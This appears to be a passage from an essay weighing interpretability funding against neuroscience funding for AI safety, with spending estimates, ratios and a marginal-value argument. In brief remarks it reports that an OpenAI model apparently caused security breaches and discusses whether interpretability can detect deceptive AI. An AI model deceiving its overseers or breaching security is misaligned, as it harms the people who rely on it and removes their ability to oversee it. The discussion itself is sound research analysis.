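Goodfire's fundraising is the clearest sign that investors expect interpretability to make money. The company raised $7 million in its first round and then $50 million from investors including Anthropic, according to Fast Company's *This startup wants to reprogram the mind of AI*. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

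The three rounds total $207 million, but a start-up normally takes several years to spend what it raises. Spending would average about $50 million a year over four years, or about $100 million a year over two. Some of the money pays for work with little connection to safety. Goodfire, for example, sells its services to companies and helped find new biological markers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a model trained on biological data. Counting half of the four-year rate gives a low estimate of $25 million a year.

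Anthropic's investment doesn't create a double count here, because the estimate for AI companies covers only their own staff.

Goodfire's market price has risen much faster than its budget. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. That is at least four times its February valuation and about 250 times the central estimate of what donors spend each year on neuroscience for AI safety. The figure doesn't belong in the total because it is a price for a company, not money spent on research.

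### How large the gap is

Interpretability spending, including grants, company research and Goodfire, is about $66–523 million a year, with a central estimate of $191 million. The corresponding estimates for neuroscience are $1.1 million for explicit safety funding, $19.7 million if part of the mixed-purpose funding counts, and $175.3 million if all of it does. The table shows how many times larger interpretability spending is, with the central estimate in parentheses.

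| Interpretability spending | Against explicit neuroscience funding | Against the central neuroscience estimate | Against the high neuroscience estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants only, $16–78 million | 15–71 times (37) | 0.8–4 times (2) | 0.1–0.4 times (0.2) |
| All spending, $66–523 million | 60–475 times (174) | 3–27 times (10) | 0.4–3 times (1.1) |

The fairest comparison is between grants whose funders give safety as the main reason. Most of the interpretability grants fit that description, so they should be compared with the $1.1 million in explicit neuroscience funding. Interpretability received more than ten times as much, even on the lowest estimate. The central ratio would fall below ten only if explicit neuroscience funding were almost four times larger than it appears. That is possible, because about half of the $1.1 million is a guess about Amaranth's staff costs, but it would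 take a large error.

The gap is much less certain if mixed-purpose funding is included. Interpretability grants are then about twice the neuroscience total, and the two could easily be equal. Most of the drop from 37 times to twice is due to Astera, whose pledges account for $16 million of the central neuroscience estimate. Without Astera's AGI program, interpretability grants would be about four times the neuroscience total.

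Adding companies and start-ups widens the gap to about tenfold, but this comparison is slightly unfair to neuroscience. The $19.7 million includes only the safety share of each mixed-purpose grant, while the interpretability figure includes all commercial research, which AI companies also fund because they want reliable products. If only half of the company and start-up spending were for safety, the central total would fall to $116 million, or about six times the neuroscience figure.

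Measured by number of researchers, the gap seems closer to the one in explicit funding. Arb Research counts one to five people working on brain-like AGI safety, the branch that includes Steven Byrnes, and four on what AI can learn from the way humans learn. Even the halved headcount for interpretability is 21 to 93 times that total of five to nine people. The comparison leaves out laboratories such as Enigma and E11 Bio, which Arb Research doesn't count as AI safety research.

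### Results on today's systems

Supporters of interpretability argue that it already works on the models people use. Goodfire says it halved a language model's hallucinations, or false statements, by using signals from inside the model to detect them and training the model against them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's investment by calling interpretability "among the best bets" for turning opaque networks into systems people can understand and steer.

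OpenAI's interest in Goodfire supports this argument. According to The Information, OpenAI's staff spent part of the summer of 2026 trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, and Sam Altman spoke with Goodfire several times. A map of a vole's hypothalamus would not have helped OpenAI explain the breaches. In November OpenAI agreed to let Goodfire's researchers work inside the company, where they will monitor and debug training runs.

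Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the help but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for the findings. If OpenAI pays for the work because it makes models more dependable, the funding shows that interpretability is useful but provides little evidence about whether it would stop a very capable system from deceiving people.

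The evidence on that is much weaker. Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, admitted to Fast Company that intervening in a model "remains crude". Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported poor results when it applied sparse autoencoders to practical tasks, and made research on them a lower priority. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks another network's activity into simpler pieces, ideally ones that people can name. Many researchers had hoped to use it to find signs of deception. Arb Research's list of critiques includes *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*.

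Even funders of interpretability seem unsure whether its methods work. Schmidt Sciences wants tools that outperform simpler baselines, and says signs of "meaningful progress" in its pilot could lead to a much larger investment, which suggests it doesn't yet consider the methods proven.

Still, a donor who expects AGI within a few years has good reason to prefer interpretability. Researchers can test an idea on an existing model and know within weeks whether it works, whereas most of the projects in Amaranth's roadmap need years of recordings first.

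### Where values come from

The case for neuroscience is that researchers could use interpretability to find an AI system's goals and still not know how to give it better ones. For example, they might discover that a system doesn't care about people but not know how to train it to care. Byrnes hopes that they can learn how by studying social instincts. Arb Research describes the related hope that, if people learn trust and honesty through mechanisms scientists can understand, AI systems might learn them in a similar way.

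The difference is real, but supporters of neuroscience can overstate it. Researchers in several branches of interpretability study where an AI system's values come from. Some trace a behavior back to the training examples that produced it. Others compare a model before and after extra training, or watch new structures form as it learns. Goodfire is also trying to give models more detailed feedback during training about what they should learn.

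Interpretability research can't explain how humans come to care about each other, because the mechanism isn't in the model. That matters less if language models can pick up good motives from human writing and feedback. Researchers could use interpretability to help find out whether models can do this, by checking whether a model that talks kindly has kind goals, but they would need much better tools than they have now.

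The two approaches could also work together. Engineers who based a reward signal on the brain's steering subsystem would still need to check what the trained AI system had learned from it, and interpretability would help them do so.

### People and methods that crossed over

Some of the money for brain research has indirectly helped interpretability. The sparse autoencoders that researchers use to interpret language models build on sparse coding, which the vision scientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used in 1996 to explain why neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges. They showed that a system trained to represent natural images with only a few active units at a time develops similar responses.

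Researchers have also moved from neuroscience to interpretability. Jack Lindsey, the lead author of Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained in theoretical neuroscience, and Adam Shai, a founder of Simplex, came from neuroscience. Arb Research compares the study of strange behavior in language models to the study of aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Studying aphasia taught scientists a lot about how healthy brains work.

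Although Astera has pledged far more to neuroscience, the largest effort in its AI safety program is Simplex, whose work on the internal structure of networks is close to interpretability.

These cases are some evidence that neuroscience can help on short timelines. They don't make a strong case for new brain recordings, because the methods interpretability researchers borrowed were mostly mathematical and already public. A donor who wanted more such borrowing could pay neuroscientists to spend a year studying AI models, which would cost much less than mapping a connectome.

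### What the gap says about the next grant

The size of the gap is only weak evidence that interpretability is the better use of safety money. Companies and investors account for more than three-quarters of the central estimate of interpretability spending, and they can profit from reliable AI but not from a theory of compassion. Grantmakers have no such incentive, but some may never have received a good neuroscience proposal.

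A donor also needs to know what the next dollar would do. Suppose that each doubling of a field's budget adds the same amount of value, so that the total value is *v* log *S*, where *S* is annual spending and *v* measures how promising the field is. An extra dollar is then worth *v*/*S*, and neuroscience is the better choice if:

$$\frac{v_{\text{interpretability}}}{v_{\text{neuroscience}}} < \frac{S_{\text{interpretability}}}{S_{\text{neuroscience}}}$$

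Under the central estimates for all spending, interpretability would have to be more than about ten times as promising as neuroscience to deserve the next dollar. Based on explicit neuroscience funding alone, it would have to be 174 times as promising.

But this assumes that neuroscience funded by others is worthless to AI safety. If all basic research into how brains compute counts, neuroscience receives $1–4 billion a year, 5 to 21 times the central estimate for interpretability. The next dollar would then be better spent on interpretability unless neuroscience were at least five times as promising.

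The right figure depends on the project. Safety donors would probably do better to fund interpretability than more recordings of the visual cortex. But a grant to study the neglected circuits behind social drives could be worth more than another interpretability grant, even to a donor who finds Byrnes's theory less promising than interpretability overall.
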